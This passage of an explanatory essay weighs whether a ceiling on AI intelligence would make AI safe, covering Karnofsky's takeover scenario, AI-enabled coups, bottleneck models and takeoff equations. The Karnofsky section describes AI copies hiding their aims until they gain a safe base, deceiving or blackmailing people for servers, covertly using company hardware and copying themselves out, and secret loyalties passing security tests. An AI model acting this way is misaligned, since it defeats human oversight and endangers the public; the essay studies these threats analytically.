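The AI Futures Project replies with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Besides the long, thin snake, the parody uses the example of a hot-air balloon, which might have negative size if size is measured by weight. It also says that a person standing on top of a train is, in some sense, larger than the train alone, which parodies the argument that people with AI will always be more intelligent than AI by itself. The AI Futures Project grants that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

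But the parody can't show that AI will have such an obvious lead over people in every respect that matters. An AI system could be more like the snake, far ahead of people by some measures and behind them by others.

Chalmers gives a more useful answer by rebuilding his argument without mentioning intelligence. The new version needs an ability, G, that can be used to increase itself, and a second ability, H, that people care about for its own sake. Programming might serve as G if better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. H could be the ability to do science or wage war. If a large enough increase in G can always produce some further increase in H, then H will rise as G does.

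Chalmers calls it a substantive open question how closely such abilities go together. He adds that even if the connection is weak, a superb programmer who is poor at strategy could still write a program that is good at it. Critics are left with a smaller but reasonable objection, that the skills that determine power may depend only loosely on the skills AI uses to improve itself.

### Alignment first, or a halt

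On this view, if AI can become far more capable than the people guarding it, ordinary safeguards will fail above some level of capability that nobody can specify in advance. The AI Futures Project would still use them while AI is close to human level, to gain time for something better. It compares the later problem to espionage, where the CIA can never stop worrying about whether some of its staff are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. For the same reason, it wants developers to be sure of an AI system's aims before the system becomes too capable to control.

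Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is on course to do that in time, so they want development to stop. Aguirre proposes an indefinite hard limit on the computing power used to train any one neural network, and a limit on how fast the network may run. He thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from less capable systems.

International control is an old idea in this tradition. Good (1962) wanted the world eventually to have only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. By contrast, when Chalmers raised the subject at the military academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would probably not block the development of human-level AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

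In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty meant to solve that problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

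Their agreement therefore starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could impose sanctions on those that refused. If necessary, it would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence outside the agreement.

The main limits apply to the total arithmetic operations used to train a system, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose such low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce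 a dangerous system. People could keep using existing AI.

Better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power, so a limit on training alone would gradually lose its effect. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

Verification relies mostly on tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few suppliers, and which frontier training needs by the thousands. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would move the chips into monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each facility was running existing models or training new ones. It would police the research ban through interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the weaker half of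 the scheme, because a few researchers working out a better training method on a whiteboard are easier to hide than a large data centre.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, risk exposing secrets during inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, so a government need not be sure that the ceiling is high before signing. They also expect a halt to reduce dangers that don't depend on misaligned superintelligence, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI.

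In 2025 they thought the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. They believed its technical measures would be enough if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that better training methods and more widely dispersed chips could make a later agreement much harder to enforce.

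## The view that a low ceiling would not make AI safe

Narayanan and Kapoor think the ceiling is low and conclude that people can control AI with ordinary precautions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI systems could overpower humanity even if none of them were smarter than the smartest people. He makes the case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog, Cold Takes.

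### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could be dangerous without being vastly more intelligent than people. In the usual story, which he takes from Bostrom, a system wins because its vastly greater intelligence lets it invent overwhelming weapons and manipulate people easily. Karnofsky leaves for later the question of why AI systems might attack people and asks only whether they could win. He supposes that people somehow keep building systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. These systems have no bodies and can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do.

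His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Adapting figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level system appears around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

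$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\text{ seconds}\approx 300\text{ million years}$$

or, put another way, could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The number is this large because Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI will take a huge amount of compute to train. If a training run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had been enough, the same calculation would give only about 6,000 copies.

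Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point. Copies with the skills of well-paid engineers and traders could earn money, rent more hardware, and work out how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled humans on another planet who have an internet connection and want to bring down civilisation.

Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by trying to switch off the servers, so in his scenario the systems mostly behave as intended until they have somewhere safe to run. They might deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while making them look busy with ordinary work. They could then do weapons research and recruit more helpers. Keeping AI on a few machines wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because one escaped system could acquire computing power and copy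 itself. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in civil wars people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because until the systems had a safe base, most of them would run in a few known places, on electricity and chips that people supply. Karnofsky calls his scenarios speculative and offers them as examples. Still, none of the early steps requires more than human ability, since human criminals also use front men and fake records.

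### Newer estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists an October 2026 estimate by Jason Li on its page *Economic impact of AI*. He calculates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence. Li's estimate isn't a direct update of Karnofsky's, because it covers many companies' chips and today's agents can't do everything a remote worker can.

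Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Dividing the same computing power by that of a human brain gives about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer. So the size of an AI workforce is very uncertain even when the hardware is known.

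A ceiling on AI's intelligence wouldn't stop the number of copies from growing. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued after AI stopped getting smarter, a budget that paid for a million copies one year would pay for 13 million the next. Only a separate limit on efficiency, such as the hardware and algorithm limits on Ord's list, would stop this growth.

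### What number and speed are worth

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives the example of 30,000 expert-level AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. Together they would do the thinking of 900,000 people. A company with 1,000 researchers would have that many systems if it replaced each researcher with 30 of them.

Davidson and Houlden then use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to suggest that a millionfold gain in effective computing power might give the company 30 million systems running at 120 times human speed. In their example these systems are also superintelligent. Under a low ceiling they would not be, but their number and speed could still rise.

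In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies of an AI working at 50 times human speed. He gets the 50 by multiplying several advantages and rounding down. Working all hours without getting tired gives a factor of three, and faster thinking gives five. Better coordination gives two, and so does varying how much computing power is used, for instance by handing some work to a cheaper, faster model. On a multiplicative scale, more than half of the speed advantage therefore comes from sources other than faster thinking.

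People already use some of these advantages. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile of daily activity regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from the company's coding agent, Codex, by running several agents in parallel.

Running more copies of an AI system and running it faster help in different ways. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for security holes at once, but they can't start step two of a proof until one of them has finished step one. Speed helps with long tasks whose steps must be done in order. A system that thinks 30 times faster than its supervisor does ten days of thinking while the supervisor sleeps for eight hours.

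A low ceiling on the quality of thought would not remove the advantages of copying. A new surgeon or engineer takes decades to raise and educate, while a copy of a skilled AI system is skilled from the start. Each copy also starts with the same knowledge, which can span more fields than any one person has time to learn.

But results don't grow in proportion to the amount of thinking. Davidson and Houlden guess that 900 times as much research labour would make AI software improve about 8 times faster, with a plausible range of 2 to 32. Extra researchers get in each other's way, and in this calculation they all share the same computing power for experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a best guess of about 20 times faster progress from 200,000 copies of the best human researcher running at 50 times human speed. Both figures are for AI research, and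 the gain would probably be smaller in medicine, where experiments take longer.

### The same skills in human hands

Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems that want to defeat humanity, but other dangers require only a person who wants to use AI to defeat humanity, or to harm or rule part of it.

Cyberattacks are the simplest case. Karnofsky believes that computer systems are full of weaknesses that can be found without exceptional talent. An attacker who can cheaply run a thousand competent AI hackers therefore doesn't need an exceptionally talented one.

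The same argument applies to weapons, up to a point. Human experts designed the weapons that already threaten millions of people. An attacker who wants to reproduce one needs expertise, willing colleagues, materials, and practical skill. Human-level AI could supply the expertise and replace many of the colleagues, but the attacker would still need the materials. Biology experiments provide some evidence on how far advice can replace laboratory skill.

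AI could also help a small group seize power. Ordinarily, a coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways around this. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few officials could also get exclusive use of AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

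A low ceiling would do little to prevent the first two routes to a coup. A robot soldier only has to be about as capable as a human soldier and much more obedient, and whether a secret loyalty stays hidden depends as much on the inspectors as on the AI. A low ceiling would weaken the third route, though exclusive use of millions of expert-level AI workers would still give an enormous advantage. A coup also doesn't require the strangest premise in Karnofsky's argument, that the AI copies would come to share an aim, because the person staging the coup gives them one.

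Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers prohibit this kind of use, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures make sense for someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the ceiling, and they address the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about.

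### Grace's objections

Grace doubts that intelligence is as great an advantage as the risk argument assumes. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, and a reputation for being trustworthy also bring power, and AI systems may lack all of them. She imagines a world in which AI systems can't vote or own property, nobody pays them, and most people treat them with suspicion.

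The point about intelligence doesn't answer Karnofsky, since he doesn't assume that AI is smarter than people, though numbers alone wouldn't be enough to give AI power either. Grace thinks people became powerful largely by sharing discoveries and coordinating, and she guesses that AI systems would be better at both. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. This is a good reason to doubt that one system slightly smarter than a person could out-invent a society, but it's also a reason to think that hundreds of millions of expert-level systems might if they worked together.

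Grace's point about legal rights and property has more force against Karnofsky. If owners keep whatever their AI systems earn, the systems can't build up wealth by working honestly. The systems in his scenario would have to steal it or hide behind human allies. But Grace adds that people might hand over power willingly if AI systems persuaded them that AIs were an oppressed minority.

Grace also says that the risk argument doesn't settle how much thinking AI will add, which is an empirical question. At first, AI could add a tiny fraction of the world's total, most of it spent on the tasks people intended. People would then have decades to learn to deal with small grabs for power. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies is an answer to this, but a much cheaper training run leads to something closer to the gradual change Grace describes, at least until people build more hardware.

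Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace objects that people will have AI help too. Karnofsky replies that the AI systems people rely on for defence may coordinate with the attackers, in which case adding more of them makes things worse. The objection therefore holds only if people can trust their AI tools. Even then, Grace expects independent AI systems to have a substantial advantage in rapidly changing situations, where a person who has to read and approve each step slows everything down. She expects tools to close most of the gap on large, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

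The AI systems might also have different goals. Grace doesn't list this as a separate objection, but in some of the worlds she describes, one system tries to make money on the stock market while others direct traffic or try to win an election for the Democrats. If each copy pursues only its own assignment, 300 million copies would not act as a single army.

Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate and doesn't argue here that they would. He says that if they did, having many companies and governments with their own AI wouldn't create a protective balance of power, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of AI against the total strength of people. There is some reason to expect copies of one system to agree more than people do, since they come from the same training. Systems with different long-term aims could also cooperate for a while against a common obstacle. Coordination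 has already happened on a smaller scale. According to the evaluation organisation METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But a lasting worldwide alliance would take far more coordination than that, and a low ceiling doesn't settle whether AI systems would achieve it.

### Which threats a low ceiling removes

| Threat | What it needs | Under a low ceiling |
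|---|---|---|
| Inventions beyond human understanding | Thinking far better than the best people's | Removed |
| Irresistible manipulation | Far more skill at persuasion than any person has | Removed |
| One system outwitting the whole world | Far better strategy than any person or team | Removed |
| Takeover by a large AI population | Number, speed, common aims and a safe base | Remains |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Cheap expert skill, plus materials for weapons | Remains |
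| A coup with AI in place of human helpers | Competence and obedience | Remains |
| A coup through exclusive superhuman abilities | Headroom, or a very large workforce | Weakened |

Milder versions of the first two threats would remain even if the ceiling were low. A large, fast AI workforce could produce inventions that people are able to understand but don't have time to study, and a defender who needs two years to figure out how a weapon works is not much better off than one who never could. Persuasion could also be dangerous without being irresistible. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat expert persuaders by writing faster and saying more, and someone trying to win an election needs to persuade only a few percent of voters.

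## The view that a high ceiling would not by itself make AI powerful

Some writers think that AI would gain power slowly however high the ceiling is, because results also depend on bottlenecks, which are inputs other than intelligence, such as experiments, materials and permission. An AI system could be far more intelligent than anyone alive and still have to wait three weeks for a cell culture to grow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, raises much the same issue when he writes of "marginal returns to intelligence".

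Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Archimedes may have been as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, sees the same problem in drug development, where making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A cleverer chemist would choose better candidates but could not make patients respond any sooner.

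Archimedes is an extreme case, since he was missing two thousand years of other people's work. An AI system would start with nearly everything people have published. Michelson and Morley ran their experiment in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so a cleverer physicist might have found the theory sooner without any new experiment.

### A model of slow experiments

To estimate how much intelligence helps when experiments take time, Luuk models research as a search through a list of hypotheses. At each step, an agent picks one and tests it. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. So β stands for intelligence, and runs from 0 (pure guessing) to 1 (perfect judgement). If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, the next test pays off with probability β + (1 − β)r, because random picks sometimes succeed too. An agent with intelligence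 β₁ therefore makes progress faster than one with β₂ by a factor of

$$M=\frac{\beta_1+(1-\beta_1)r}{\beta_2+(1-\beta_2)r}$$

Suppose a superintelligence has β₁ = 0.9 and an ordinary agent has β₂ = 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligence is only about 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works well. If one in ten is productive, it is about 4.8 times as fast. As the productive share r approaches 0, guessing becomes useless and the speed ratio M approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, the maximum for any problem, however hard.

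Luuk then simulated six scenarios, each with 100 real hypotheses. The agent knew some of them at the start, and could test others only after confirming the ones they depended on. Most scenarios also included dead-end hypotheses. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. In two scenarios, ten hypotheses on which many others depended also needed authorisation, which made digital tests of them take 20 times as long and physical tests 5 times as long. The times below show how long the agent took to make every gain it could, averaged over 100 runs.

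| Scenario | Known at start | Duds per real hypothesis | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligence's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
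| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk thinks these results create a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to transform the physical world within days. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many duds to avoid. But adding duds increased the speed-up because the ordinary agent wasted much more time, while the superintelligence's time only rose from 12.2 to 13.1. When tests are slow, good judgement can't reduce the total time below what the necessary tests take. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

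The same numbers are less reassuring when converted to time. If each physical test takes a month, the ordinary agent needs more than seven years and the superintelligence needs ten months. Slow tests set a minimum time, but they also make choosing the right test far more valuable.

Authorisation delays made the superintelligence 4.9 times slower in the digital scenario and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that such delays disproportionately affect the more intelligent agent, because it had been wasting so little time. But the delays added slightly more time for the ordinary agent, 56 units against 41, so the superintelligence's lead grew from about 80 units to about 95, even though it shrank as a ratio.

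### How much of the limit the model assumes

Since β can't exceed 1, no agent can be more than 1/β₂ times as fast as a rival with intelligence β₂. The limit of nine therefore comes largely from Luuk's choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent's β, and the model includes no measurement of β for human scientists. When Luuk tried weaker agents, the superintelligence was up to 55 times as fast as one with a β of 0.009 and up to 82 times as fast as one with a β of 0.0009. If people working in an unfamiliar field are more like those weaker agents, there is much more room to outpace them than the table suggests.

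The model also lists every hypothesis from the start, so a superintelligence in it can choose well among existing ideas but can't think of a new one. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations.

Apart from the authorisation delays, every test in a scenario takes the same time. The agent runs one test at a time and learns only yes or no. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing half of them together, testing the mixture, and then repeatedly halving whichever group works takes only about ten. Luuk replies that more informative tests would save little, because a perfect agent already wastes almost no tests. But it avoids waste because the model assumes it knows which hypothesis is best before testing it. The agent also has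 to confirm about ten hypotheses separately, whereas a confident engineer could build the whole machine, switch it on, and confirm all ten at once.

A cleverer system might also invent faster tests. Luuk points out that a new method is itself a hypothesis and takes time to validate, but accepts that it could then make later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves out this speedup. A better microscope, for example, may take years to develop but saves time for everyone who uses it. The model is most convincing where researchers can't speed up what they are measuring, such as the effects of a drug over twenty years.

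### Institutions and the spread of technology

Some bottlenecks come from the way people organise themselves. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares AI to markets and bureaucracies rather than to a new kind of mind. In their account, all three help people coordinate by reducing a complicated world to a summary, such as a price, a census category, or a language model's statistical picture of its training text. Every summary leaves something out, and they think this would still be true if something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) produced the summaries.

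They are responding to people who expect AI to replace officials. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's programme of cuts to the US government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

Farrell and Shalizi object that officials often have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. The US War Production Board, for example, had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. More computing power can't help officials find the correct balance, because there isn't one until people decide how much each aim matters. Governments can also act on bad information. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi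 expect officials to find ways to mislead an AI system too, for instance by shaping the documents it reads.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to govern well, but a weaker one against expecting it to gain power, since a ruler who doesn't care about civilians has no trade-off to settle. Farrell and Shalizi's own example of the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade shows how people can exploit a crude summary. Buyers relied on a few broad grades, so the owners of grain elevators bought from farmers, mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and sold it for more. A clever AI system could look for similar gaps in other institutions.

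Narayanan and Kapoor think that improving AI methods, developing useful products and changing how people work each have their own speed limit. Electricity, for example, did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign whole factories around the production line and change how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it doesn't depend on their separate claim that the ceiling is low.

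Where mistakes can cause serious harm, caution slows adoption further. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A cleverer system might have caught that mistake, but hospitals would still have good reason to test the next tool slowly. Some knowledge, such as the effects of new drugs or economic policies, also requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

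### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a hard test for this view because programmers don't have to wait for slow physical processes such as cell growth. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The full range of tools, up to agents that work on their own, increased commits (saved batches of changes) by 180% and the number of lines changed about 17-fold. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

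Developers might adopt tools when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on a GitHub subscription without AI features. They found no lasting effect.

They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

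Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a person's work at the next stage. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the stage before rises by 1%. If that input becomes unlimited while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output grows by a factor of only

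$$(1-\theta)^{-1/3}$$

An infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by just 26% if θ = 0.5, and would slightly more than double it if θ = 0.9. The limit disappears if AI can also do the later work.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives an even smaller estimate of the gain. AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but this has raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

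These bottlenecks may be partly temporary. Autocomplete, which only suggests code as a developer types, raised releases by 10%, and agents that also help with later stages raised them by another 20%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's view that companies still use workflows designed before AI. Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the stages where work piles up. This resembles how factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before electricity paid off, though software teams should be able to reorganize in less than the 40 years that took.

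### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful adopters, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

People can use a tool without relying on it heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

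The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their own systems immediately, though research has its own bottlenecks. The project expects that if these companies built a superintelligence, it could also help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

It makes sense to judge AI's power by its boldest adopters, because slow adoption in a country's hospitals would not protect it from a neighbouring army that adopts AI quickly. Even a reckless army would still need factories to build its drones, however, so physical bottlenecks would slow it.

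Purely digital work has fewer of these obstacles, as Luuk accepts. Luuk's examples include moving money at machine speed and using login credentials to reconfigure cloud computers. In the digital scenario without authorisation delays, the superintelligence finished in 10.5 units of time, which could mean minutes. The coding study doesn't count against this, because the slow stages it found were between writing code and getting people to use it. Someone writing a program to break into a bank can skip most of those stages, because the program only has to work once and doesn't need a reviewer's approval or customers.

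### Restricting control instead of intelligence

Luuk concludes that governments and companies should concentrate on what AI systems can do and know, and worry less about limiting how intelligent they are. Luuk bases this on a formula for an agent's impact, IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C are scores from 0 to 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control (the actions open to the agent). By this formula, an agent with no control has no impact, while one with a lot of control can do great harm without being intelligent.

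Luuk doesn't offer the formula as an exact law, and it would be implausible as one. It equals C(1 + K + IK), so if knowledge and control stay fixed, going from no intelligence to superintelligence can't raise impact by more than half. The formula therefore assumes much of what Luuk wants to show about the importance of control. It also leaves out how easily an intelligent agent could gain more control.

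Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Luuk recommends least privilege. Luuk also wants organisations to divide sensitive actions among several people, keep dangerous knowledge out of training data, and require a physical step, such as turning a key, for important digital actions. Luuk calls this last measure putting "physics in the loop".

Luuk's simulation gives some support to limiting intelligence instead of control. Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.1 slowed the agent 8.6-fold in the digital scenario and 8.9-fold in the physical one, while authorisation delays slowed it only 4.9-fold and 1.9-fold. Longer delays would have slowed it more. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but argues that a deliberately limited system would be less useful and that someone else would build a more intelligent one. Luuk concedes that commercial pressure also works against restrictions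 on control. A company that wants its agents to work through the night has a good reason to remove the step where a person authorises their actions.

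## How the distance to the ceiling changes the expected takeoff

AI research avoids many of the bottlenecks that slow drug development, because most of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, could therefore run on software improvements alone. If progress kept accelerating on fixed hardware, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

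The course of such an explosion depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. The returns to research determine whether each improvement speeds up or delays the next. The speed of the feedback loop depends on how long a system takes to produce a better successor. The distance to the effective limit is how much better software can get on given hardware before further work yields almost nothing. An opinion about the height of the ceiling concerns only this distance, which by itself is weak evidence about how fast takeoff would be.

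### The growth equation

Many models of AI improving AI share a simple equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{r}$$

A is a measure of capability, k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that A reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then, and a ceiling is one reason it might:

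$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{r}\left(1-\frac{A}{A_{\max}}\right)$$

While A is far below the ceiling, A_max, the bracket is almost 1 and the ceiling has no noticeable effect. As A approaches A_max, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. With r = 1 this is the logistic equation, which gives the S-shaped curve of a population that runs out of space.

Anyone who reads the original papers should watch out for the letter r. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also use it, but for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Written as ρ to keep the two apart, their quantity is related to Ord's exponent by

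$$r=1+p\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when twice as many researchers work in parallel. Both r and ρ have their tipping point at 1, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Davidson and Houlden's median guesses are ρ = 1.2 and p = 0.3, which make r only 1.05. At those values each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

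### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes one month, and growth stops abruptly at the ceiling. The table shows how long AI takes to reach it if each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (r ≈ 1.3), and if each takes 1.2 times as long (r ≈ 0.7).

| Distance to the ceiling | Doublings needed | Each takes 0.8 times as long | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
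|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 3.3 | 2.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 20 | 4.9 months | 187 months |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 53 | 5.0 months | more than 6,000 years |

When each doubling takes less time than the last, raising the ceiling makes the final AI system far more capable but barely delays it. Moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude makes the final system ten billion times more capable and delays its arrival by less than two days. Two people could therefore disagree enormously about the ceiling and still expect the same few months to prepare.

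If each doubling takes longer than the last, it also hardly matters whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away, because progress fades long before AI gets near a distant limit. The twentieth doubling alone takes 32 months.

The distance to the ceiling affects the length of the takeoff more when returns are close to the tipping point. If Davidson and Houlden's medians are held constant and the first doubling takes one month, a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away would take about 15 months to reach, and one 16 orders of magnitude away would take about 25.

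### How short the loop can get

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish a piece of work before anyone can benefit from it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that a singularity is impossible if this time cannot fall below some positive minimum.

If every trip round the loop takes at least a week, AI can complete at most 52 trips in a year. Each trip adds a finite amount to its capability, so its capability at the end of the year is finite, however quickly the improvements grow. To reach infinite capability by a given date, AI would have to complete infinitely many trips before then, so the time per trip would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, sketched such a case in 1985. In his example, AIs that do research take two years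 to double the speed of computer chips. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already redesign its own scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) in seconds. But scaffolding is a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects the gains from redesigning it to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

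A floor on how long each trip round the loop takes also makes the height of the ceiling matter more to the timetable. In the example with accelerating doublings, suppose each trip doubles capability and takes at least a week. A ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away then takes about 7 months to reach, and one 16 orders away takes more than 14 months. Without the floor, each took about 5 months.

Ord therefore describes an explosion in phases. Progress is at first exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, so the growth rate rises. Once generation times can't fall any further, progress settles into a much faster exponential, which lasts until capability gets close enough to some ceiling to level off. If the ceiling were low enough for AI to reach it while the growth rate was still rising, the fast exponential phase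 would not happen.

An intelligence explosion without a singularity could still be worryingly fast. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Estimating the distance to the limit

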